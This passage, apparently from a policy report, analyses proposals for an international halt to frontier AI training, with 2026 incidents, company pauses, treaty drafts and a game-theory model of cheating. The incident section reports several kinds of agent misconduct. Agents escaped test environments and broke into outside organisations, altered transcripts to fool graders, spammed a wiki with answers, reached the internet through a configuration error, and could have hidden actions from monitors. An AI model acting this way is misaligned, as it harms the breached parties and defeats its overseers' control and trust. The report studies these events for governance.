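| Can others detect a violation? | Not small underground tests | Yes, from outside | Yes, but sometimes years later | Large data centres are visible, but not what they compute |
| Is there a substitute? | Only laboratory work | Underground tests | Yes, at moderate cost | Existing models, but they do not give the same lead |
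| Do reluctant members get anything? | Weapon designs for Britain | Continued underground tests | Money for poorer states | No settled plan |
| What do outsiders lose? | Nothing | Reputation | Trade with members | Possibly access to chips |
| What is a secret violation worth? | Some technical progress | Little, as secrecy is difficult | Money | Possibly a lasting lead |

The ozone regime can tolerate slow detection. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one of the main CFCs had been rising since about 2012, although countries were declaring almost no production. A year later other researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. The violation somewhat delayed the recovery of the ozone layer, but it gave no one power over others. An AI developer that trained in secret for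 six years during a halt could be far ahead of its rivals by the time they found out.

A secret advance could also become useful sooner in AI than in weapons. New warheads take years to build and deploy, and in 1961 the United States had a large arsenal to rely on while it caught up. Developers can use a finished AI model immediately, including for research on its successor. In Gan's model of a pause, a follower is six months behind the leader when both stop, and both keep acquiring chips. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level, but after two years it would need less than six. These figures come from an assumed scenario and are not estimates for any real country, but they illustrate why a halt could become harder to keep as it went on, even if everyone had complied so far.

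Inspection would face the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. A large data centre is as hard to hide as a battleship, but finding one would not prove a violation, because the chips that train a frontier model also serve customers and run scientific calculations. Inspectors would have to learn what the chips were doing, which could expose a company's research methods, its customers' data or military work that may be on the same machines. A sensor like the one at the missile factory would help if it could distinguish training from other work without copying either. Gan's model counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so it leaves out this security risk.

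The greatest difference between the ozone agreement and a halt to AI training is that ozone-depleting chemicals had substitutes. Refrigerators still worked with new coolants, which DuPont could sell. An AI company that stopped training would give up the advantage of having a better model than its rivals, and no substitute provides that. The members of the ozone fund could also calculate the cost of converting a factory, but nobody knows how much to pay a government for giving up a lead it might have had.

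A country outside the agreement could also do more damage to an AI halt than to the test ban. The 1963 treaty survived 73 atmospheric tests by France and China, which were years behind the superpowers. A halt between the United States and China might likewise survive continued training by a country that was far behind, but not by one that could soon overtake them.

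## The AI incidents and company pauses of 2026

No states or companies agreed to halt AI training together in 2026. But American developers stopped parts of their own work at least five times, and the US government made one of them switch off two models for several weeks. Most of the stops came after AI agents had broken into other people's computers. An agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser.

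### Break-ins during tests

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced for the test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. Agents running on these models left the closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

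Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the company contained it and went to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the activity with its own test.

*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) draws on an investigation by Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack that lasted several days. The investigators warned that their automated tools may have overstated how far the agents coordinated. Outsiders cannot check the findings because they have no access to the full transcripts.

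The purpose of the attack is open to dispute. Nolan's July report describes it as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. According to Simon, many agents assumed that a grader would judge them by inspecting their transcripts, and some tried to alter the transcripts. The grader did not inspect them.

An earlier episode went unnoticed for longer. Other OpenAI agents, which had permission only to read the web, found a way to edit a German programming wiki. Starting in May, they made about 17,000 edits, sharing answers to their tasks. People had edited the wiki about 20 times in the previous decade. The outsiders who reconstructed the episode could not tell whether the agents were being trained or evaluated.

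In June, OpenAI agents opened files on an Australian Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September. Other developers also had incidents to report, most of which appear in a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*:

| Developer | Incident | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
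| OpenAI | Files opened on a Medicare portal in June | The Australian government learned of it in September |
| OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face noticed about a week before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July |
| Anthropic | Break-ins at three organisations during tests | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced the result on 30 July |
| Meta | Break-in at another company during a test by the security firm Irregular | Meta disclosed it by 5 August and blamed a misconfiguration |
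| Google | Break-ins at three companies in May | Google disclosed them on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal |

The count has kept growing. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November, and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". The lawsuit's figure is an allegation that no court has tested yet. It also cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's total, because one incident can affect several organisations.

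It is not always clear whose agents were responsible. In September the research group Transluce described attempts to hack a Canadian government website. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

The public depended mostly on the companies to report these incidents. Google took about four months to disclose its break-ins, and did so only when a newspaper asked. The health regulations give a state at most three days to assess and report an unusual outbreak.

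### The dispute over the danger

Few people deny that the break-ins happened, but people draw different conclusions from them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow development without stopping it. In an essay of 30 November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology and believes that companies can build it safely. But he thinks safety work needs time to catch up. In September he had argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that doing so could make AI much safer, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

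Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed in September that development should slow. On 30 November he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they worry about rogue agents, but also that even a system that follows its developers' intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded what people can understand. They also pointed to the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's own pause in September. Common limits would bind its rivals too, so the proposal serves OpenAI's interests, but a company that would halt only if its rivals did would make the same request in good faith.

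Altman's earlier promise is a small test of how such commitments hold up. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing employee-level access, with offices and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which will examine its models and safeguards using some of the resources its own researchers use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of employee-level access. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can black out confidential information in Apollo's reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The agreements cover a first phase, so OpenAI may still keep the whole promise.

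The more than 1,200 employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Their main concern, as Nolan reports, is that AI systems may take over the design of their successors while nobody can be sure that those systems do what their developers intend. Each generation could then build the next faster than people can check it. The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, but did not ask any company to do so now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they don't want a pause.

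There is some evidence of the feared acceleration in AI progress. In the autumn METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. The estimate covers one company, and well-specified tasks leave out much of what researchers do, such as choosing which question to ask.

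Other researchers doubt that AI is close to running its own development. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to settle much, and developers have released stronger models since. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that today's language models can lead to human-level intelligence. His argument bears more on the signatories' fear than on the incidents of 2026, when agents well short of that level broke into several companies.

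The Trump administration is mainly concerned with the contest with China. On 20 November the president said that the United States was ahead and China second, and that "Whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred term, super intelligence (quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he had opposed global regulation that could constrain AI at a summit in Shenzhen the day before. But his government had restricted American models on national security grounds during the summer. It objects more to rules that others would help write than to stopping a model.

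Beijing has also rejected a slowdown, though it wants cooperation on safety. Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against AI's risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Beijing's refusal probably has much to do with being behind the United States. Amodei thinks the best American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and a halt would preserve that gap, much as the test moratorium kept the Soviet Union behind in 1961. In the payoff example, a joint halt was stable only if the more sceptical side also thought the danger large enough. In this case, both governments that would have to enforce the halt are sceptical.

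### Why a capability is a poor trigger

An agreement to halt at a set level of capability needs a measurement that the parties will accept when it would trigger the halt. One candidate is METR's time horizon. METR gives a model tasks, estimates how long a skilled person would need for each, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR produced three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The model sometimes cheated by getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, and the estimates differ in how they treat those runs. Counting them as failures gives a lower estimate than counting them as successes.

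The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of between four and five doublings. Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, and at that pace the gap equals about a year and a half of progress. If two governments had agreed to halt training once any model passed a time horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far below the limit by the first figure and well above it by the other two. METR also considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours, so two of the three figures could not serve as a basis for a treaty.

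A government that wanted to continue training could correctly say that a model which cheats has not done the task. A government that wanted to stop could reasonably answer that a model able to fool its graders is more worrying than one that fails without cheating. By comparison, the two estimates of how long the IEA's March release could replace the traffic through Hormuz were only 30 per cent apart.

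OpenAI prefers a different measure, perplexity, used alongside other tests. It shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text, and lower is better. If a model always gives the correct fragment a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence"), Pachocki acknowledges that companies' numbers are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements that come from having a model reason step by step.

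Comparison is difficult partly because each developer cuts text into fragments in its own way. Suppose one company's model has a perplexity of 4 on a text that it cuts into 100 fragments, and a rival's model predicts the whole text equally well but cuts it into 125. The rival's perplexity is then 4 to the power of 100/125, or about 3, so its model looks better. The parties could agree on a common text and count whole words or characters instead, which would solve this problem but not the one with step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

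### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's pauses in August and September both followed incidents, and no agreed threshold triggered either. The table lists these and the year's other stops.

| Stop | Who decided | What stopped | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US government | All use of the two Anthropic models | Several weeks | Anthropic restored access |
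| OpenAI, August | OpenAI | Task-based training of models meant for release | Two weeks | Training resumed |
| Anthropic, summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and outside hacking tests | Several weeks for the environments | No end date announced with the pause |
| OpenAI, September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |
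| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Public release of one model | Open-ended | OpenAI dropped the planned October date |
| Anthropic, November | Anthropic | First stage of training for its newest model | At least six weeks | Due to end in January |

OpenAI's August pause was a response to the Hugging Face attack. The company announced the pause on 18 August and also delayed its largest planned run of task-based training until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed its pause at the end of August. That pause covered only some of the simulated settings in which its models practise tasks, so most of its training could continue.

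OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It then set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research systems, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so its rivals had no public notice of it for three weeks. In a coordinated halt, this kind of silence would be enough to make the other members suspect defection. The Straits Times adds that METR and Redwood had found new vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected the safeguards it uses, but the two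 groups had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said it had to weigh the model's greater capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had already trained the model, and shelving it kept it from customers. In terms of the risk that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, this did not narrow the gap between the company's best model and its safety work.

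Anthropic's delay in November is the closest of the six to a halt in training, because it postpones the stage in which a new model first learns from text. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

### The order to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Accounts of the June suspension differ in emphasis. Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, says the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend the models and that the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Nolan writes that Anthropic suspended them to comply with export controls. The accounts are compatible, because the Commerce Department administers export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive. The government probably ordered a limit on foreign access, which Anthropic met by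 shutting the models down completely, since a company that serves customers worldwide over the internet may be unable to exclude every foreigner reliably. Neither account quotes the order, so its exact terms remain uncertain.

Soon afterwards the administration made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, because officials thought it had similar capabilities. These interventions are the best evidence that a government can quickly stop the use of a frontier model under existing laws. They are weaker evidence that it can stop training, since neither account mentions Anthropic having to do so. Amir also reports Anthropic's complaint that the vulnerability behind the order could be reproduced with rival systems, so suspending one company's models removed only part of the danger.

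### What a pause costs a company

No company has said how much its pause cost. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects a recent month over a year, had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. At that rate Anthropic takes in about $1.25 billion a week, but a delay in training does not interrupt those sales, because customers keep using the existing models. The company loses revenue later if a rival has a better model to sell in the meantime. Suspending models already on sale, as happened in June, reduces revenue immediately.

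Amodei called his six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. Against a Chinese developer six to 12 months behind, it would use up between an eighth and a quarter. For a pause this short, American competitors are therefore a greater threat than Chinese ones, and an agreement among American companies alone would remove much of the risk. A year-long pause, however, could use up the whole lead over China.

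Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version in February 2026 removed the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is the position of the player in the payoff example who will not halt alone. The November delay shows that the company can still choose to slow down when no rule requires it, but it can also end such a delay whenever it chooses.

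Investors now have more money at stake. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares began trading on the 19th. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work. That delay is a sacrifice of a kind, though OpenAI was also reported that month to be seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

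Shareholders do not necessarily punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent, to $106.45, on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI. Investors may have thought that six weeks hardly mattered, or that a careful company was less likely to face lawsuits and government orders. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and a single day's rise can have many causes. A longer halt that let a rival overtake the company would test investors' support more.

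### The channel between Washington and Beijing

When Xi visited Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House's description does not define an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, which would cover fewer incidents than a duty to report every break-in.

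The channel could be useful even to governments that trust each other very little. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, argues that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A government that could do so quickly might avoid retaliation, so it would have its own reasons to use the channel. But a government can share only what it knows. If an American company takes four months to disclose a break-in, as Google did, Washington may have nothing to tell Beijing until long after the danger has passed.

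Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during Trump's visit for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, but made little progress on a channel for notifying each other of serious incidents. The two sides had by then agreed in principle to explore one, though its scope and operation were still unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not conduct major military actions by itself, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to Bloomberg's report in The Straits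 Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said. He had previously insisted that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. Nothing the two governments have announced requires either to stop or slow any training.

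The dialogue also has limits. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, wrote in September that it must not "drift toward global governance". On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States issued new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. If so, China would have little reason to accept limits on training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

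### The Paris call

The Paris call for AI safety and security, published in November, has a wider membership and commits its signatories to more. Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, along with ten companies that include OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. According to BetaKit, the companies agreed to permit some independent testing of their models, give early warnings, and shut systems down when something goes wrong, to prevent "cascading systemic risks". The signatories also agreed to disclose the capabilities and risks of frontier models and to follow common technical standards.

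The promise to shut systems down comes closer to a commitment to stop than anything else in the year's agreements. It seems to cover systems already running, as in the June suspension, so a company could keep the promise while training a more capable successor. It is also unclear who would decide that something had gone wrong or what would happen to a company that refused to act. If each company decides for itself, the call may add little to what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 without it. The call's early warnings might add more if they reach the governments concerned faster than the news of the Medicare files reached Australia.

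The United States and China have not signed the Paris call, although it remains open to them. Google and Meta have not joined either, and AI agents from both companies were among those that broke into other organisations in 2026.

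## Proposals for an international halt to frontier training

Some supporters of a coordinated halt want developers to stop frontier training. Others want halt readiness, meaning that governments prepare the law, monitoring and procedures for a halt and decide later whether to use them.

### Halting and becoming able to halt

"Pacing the Frontier", the petition that AI company employees signed in July 2026, makes the second request. The signatories fear that AI systems will soon design their own successors. If that happened within months, governments would have little time to develop a monitoring system.

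A complete verification system would probably take years to build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that chips that can securely report how they are being used are two to five years away, although weaker versions might take only months. Until then, inspectors would have to visit the data centres. Governments could already map chip locations, fund verification research, recruit experts, open hotlines between American and Chinese officials and refrain from building secret data centres. None of these steps would make a developer lose its lead, so even a government that doubts the danger could accept them.

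Scher and colleagues argue against delaying a halt. They say nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and once someone has trained such a model, governments must control its use as well as further training. Chips also spread to more places while governments wait. The conflicting time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol support the claim that a clear warning is hard to get. But the same uncertainty means nobody can show that the next model will be dangerous, so a government that halts now may give up several harmless generations of AI.

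An earlier proposal, made by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in 2023, concerned companies rather than states. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model failed would pause the relevant work and notify its rivals. The rivals would pause similar work, and nobody would resume without adequate safeguards. Alaga and Schuett described several versions, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal requirement. Rivals who agree to hold back their products may break competition law, which is one reason to involve governments. A duty to notify would also have prevented OpenAI's three weeks of silence after it restarted training in October 2026.

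### A treaty limit on training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. To prevent that outcome, they have written a full draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that other states would join. Its restrictions would apply from the day it took effect, without an incident or test result to trigger them, because the team does not trust anyone to recognise the right moment to impose them.

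Developers could train freely up to 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ they would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either could refuse. Above 10²⁴ the treaty would ban training, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Further training of existing models would be capped at 10²³ FLOP, but people could keep using those models. The limits are deliberately strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the threshold for the ban.

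To enforce these limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Every member would have 120 days to move all clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities, or to declare the facilities where they already stand. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. At the same speed per chip, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would pass the upper limit of 10²⁴ in 12 days. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips, but are unsure about one of 1,000.

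A limit on computing alone would not stop progress, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model trained three years from now with 10²⁴ FLOP would match one trained today with 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that makes models more capable or more efficient to train, and research on more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations, and whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum.

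Each member could face up to 20 short-notice inspections a year, the number that the United States and Britain wanted in the Soviet Union in 1960. But every member of the treaty's council would have to consent to an inspection, and the council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies, although the draft forbids members to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring.

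A violator could face closer monitoring, the loss of chips or sanctions, whereas the WHO cannot fine a state that hides an outbreak. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy its data centre. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack. Countries that never joined could be treated the same way.

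The treaty would have no end date, and Scher and colleagues think it might have to last for decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have reliably solved problems in alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) for years and agree on how to make superintelligence safe. Strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring would also have to be in place. A country could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would first have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still be a target if it began to build superintelligence.

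### Plan A and the hardwired pause

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed accounts of how AI might develop. The group recommends the scenario but does not predict it. In it, the United States and China together delay superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030, until 2040. According to the economist Li Gan's summary, they agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Because the pause depends on a level of capability, the two governments would have to agree on how to measure it.

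During the pause, each side declares its computing capacity, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Researchers work in the open, which helps outsiders judge the risks but also spreads methods that a secret project could use. One of the scenario's authors, replying to critics online, wrote that a stricter alternative the group calls Plan S "might even be better". The critics described Plan S as an attempt to gain more than 25 years.

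Both designs leave the world with chips that can train a frontier model, so someone has to check what those chips compute. An October 2026 proposal for a "hardwired pause" would have states replace them with chips that can only run approved models. There are two broad ways to build such a chip. It can be locked to run only models with a valid digital signature, but a government might try to break the lock. Or the manufacturer can build the model's weights into the circuits, which is much harder to undo but makes the chip useless for any later model.

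With such chips, inspectors would no longer need to know what a data centre was computing, so companies and armed forces might not have to reveal their secrets. Inspectors would have to count the old chips, watch their destruction and monitor the factories. Cheating would take longer, because a country would first need a hidden stock of training chips or a secret factory. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world scrapped its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They did not propose this because they wanted people to be able to keep using existing AI.

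The replacement period would be the most dangerous, since a country that gave up its chips first would be vulnerable to one that kept them. Rivals could reduce this risk by replacing their chips in matched batches, but each would still wonder whether the other had declared its whole stock.

| | Draft treaty | Plan A | Hardwired pause (as the design implies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The treaty takes effect | AI reaches the level of top experts | States agree to replace their chips |
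| Verification | Chip registers, inspectors, monitoring of researchers | Chip counts, audited data centres, open research | Checks on chip types, destruction and factories |
| Penalty | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force | At least the rival's return to racing | A defector must first obtain training chips |
| Length | Unlimited, perhaps decades | Five years | Until states make training chips again |
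| Way out | Safety conditions, or withdrawal without chips | Planned restart in 2040 | Slow and visible rebuilding |

### How long rivals could keep a halt

Gan asks when two rivals would voluntarily keep a pause like the one in Plan A if each could secretly resume training. In the main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. At first, four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from learning what the leader has already discovered, so its progress slows as the gap closes and there is less left to learn.

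If the follower's research speed is constant, it catches up more slowly as the gap narrows. Suppose the gap is 100 points, and each month the follower gains 3.4 points from its own research plus 13 per cent of the remaining gap by learning from the leader. At first it gains about 16 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it continued. It gains about 10 a month with 50 points left and less than 4 near the end, so closing the gap takes about 12 months.

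The catch-up time falls during the halt because Gan assumes that each country's computing capacity keeps doubling every six months and its research speed every year. After 12 months of honest compliance, a secret programme would need 8.61 months to catch the leader, and after 24 months it would need 5.74. The leader therefore has less time to respond, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

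Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the halt and 1 if both race. If one country advances in secret and its rival does not respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. A country that discovers cheating in time will start racing, because 1 is better than 0.6. If q is the chance of timely discovery, the cheater's average payoff is 3.2 − 2.2q, which falls below the 2.5 from compliance when q is above about 32 per cent. With these payoffs, monitoring that catches a third of cheats in time is enough to deter cheating.

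Keeping the same chance of discovery costs more as the window gets shorter. Monitors must be able to find a secret programme in 31 months on average if the window is 12 months, and in 15 months if it is 5.74 months. In Gan's example, each country's monitoring cost is 27 × 0.383 divided by the window in months, where 0.383 follows from the 32 per cent chance of discovery. Neither country will accept a cost above 1.5, the difference in value between keeping the halt and racing. The cost reaches 1.5 when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the halt.

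| Months into the halt | Response window (months) | Monitoring cost | Payoff after monitoring | Better than racing (1)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

In the example, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation from the start, while halving it keeps the halt going until month 31.8. By then the planned three-year pause has less time left than a cheat would need, so the scheduled restart comes first. Agreeing to do the same amount of safety research, and letting each other verify it, extends cooperation to month 25.5 because it makes a kept agreement safer and so more valuable. If the leader takes two months to restart after discovering a breach, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9.

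These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs without evidence to guide them, and took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The model also treats it as a lasting defeat if the follower overtakes the paused leader. In the same calibration, a leader that waited out all three years would still reach the final level of capability first, at month 39.6, because it does research faster, so the follower gains little by cheating if arriving first is all that matters.

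The length of the halt also depends on how dangerous the race is. The payoffs above are based on a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both race. In the scenario that Gan uses for the speed of AI progress, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent risk. A leader that discovers cheating would then rather wait than join the race, so its threat to race is not believable. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and the halt can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario where the race carries a 28 per cent risk, avoiding it is worth so little that cooperation ends almost at once. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 5.3 in the milder scenario.

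Rivals that are more evenly matched have less time. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and a halt could not begin at the original monitoring cost. American restrictions on selling chips to China could therefore make a halt easier to keep, although they also give Beijing a reason to refuse one.

Monitoring just strong enough to remove the incentive to cheat would still let 68 per cent of attempts succeed. That may be tolerable if governments always follow their incentives, but it is a poor guarantee if a single secret project could cause a catastrophe. To catch nine in ten attempts with a 12-month window, each country would have to spend about 5.2 in the model's units, more than three times what it gains from the halt.

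### How a halt ends

The IEA's 2026 release was due to last nearly a year, so a halt of a year or two would not be unusually long by comparison. Oil already delivered stays delivered even if a member then stops, and the release ends when the market recovers or the promised barrels run out. During a halt, however, members keep accumulating chips, so the reward for cheating grows and the agreement weakens. Yet in Gan's main scenario a longer halt reduces the risk of catastrophe further, from 80 per cent in a race to 27 per cent after a 12-month joint pause with safety research and 7 per cent after a 24-month one.

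Those reductions rest on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger for both, perhaps by using its AI to block unsafe projects. If each country instead runs its own development to the end, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent. Members therefore need to settle how they will develop AI afterwards, as well as when to resume.

The terms for ending an agreement to halt frontier training have received little attention. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and ozone provide for their own ending. None sets conditions under which the whole treaty lapses because its purpose has been achieved. Most only explain how a dissatisfied member can leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, had no end date, but the United States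 withdrew in 2002, citing the need to defend itself against terrorists and hostile states.

Finke judges conditions for ending a halt by how well they track the real danger, how easily members can agree that they have been met, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether they have worked in earlier treaties. A fixed date is easy to verify but has nothing to do with safety, and developers could spend the last year of the halt preparing for a rush. A period without AI incidents is also easy to check, but a state that wanted to prolong the halt could stage an incident, and good behaviour by old models proves little about new ones. The break-ins of 2026 would have kept such a halt in force without showing whether the next generation was dangerous.

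Finke considers progress in safety the most accurate condition, but it is hard to define. Members could, for example, require that paid testers fail to make a model produce harmful output. In one published test, no tester broke the system on all ten test cases in about 3,000 hours of work. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Treaty members relying on the first result would have declared the system safe too soon.

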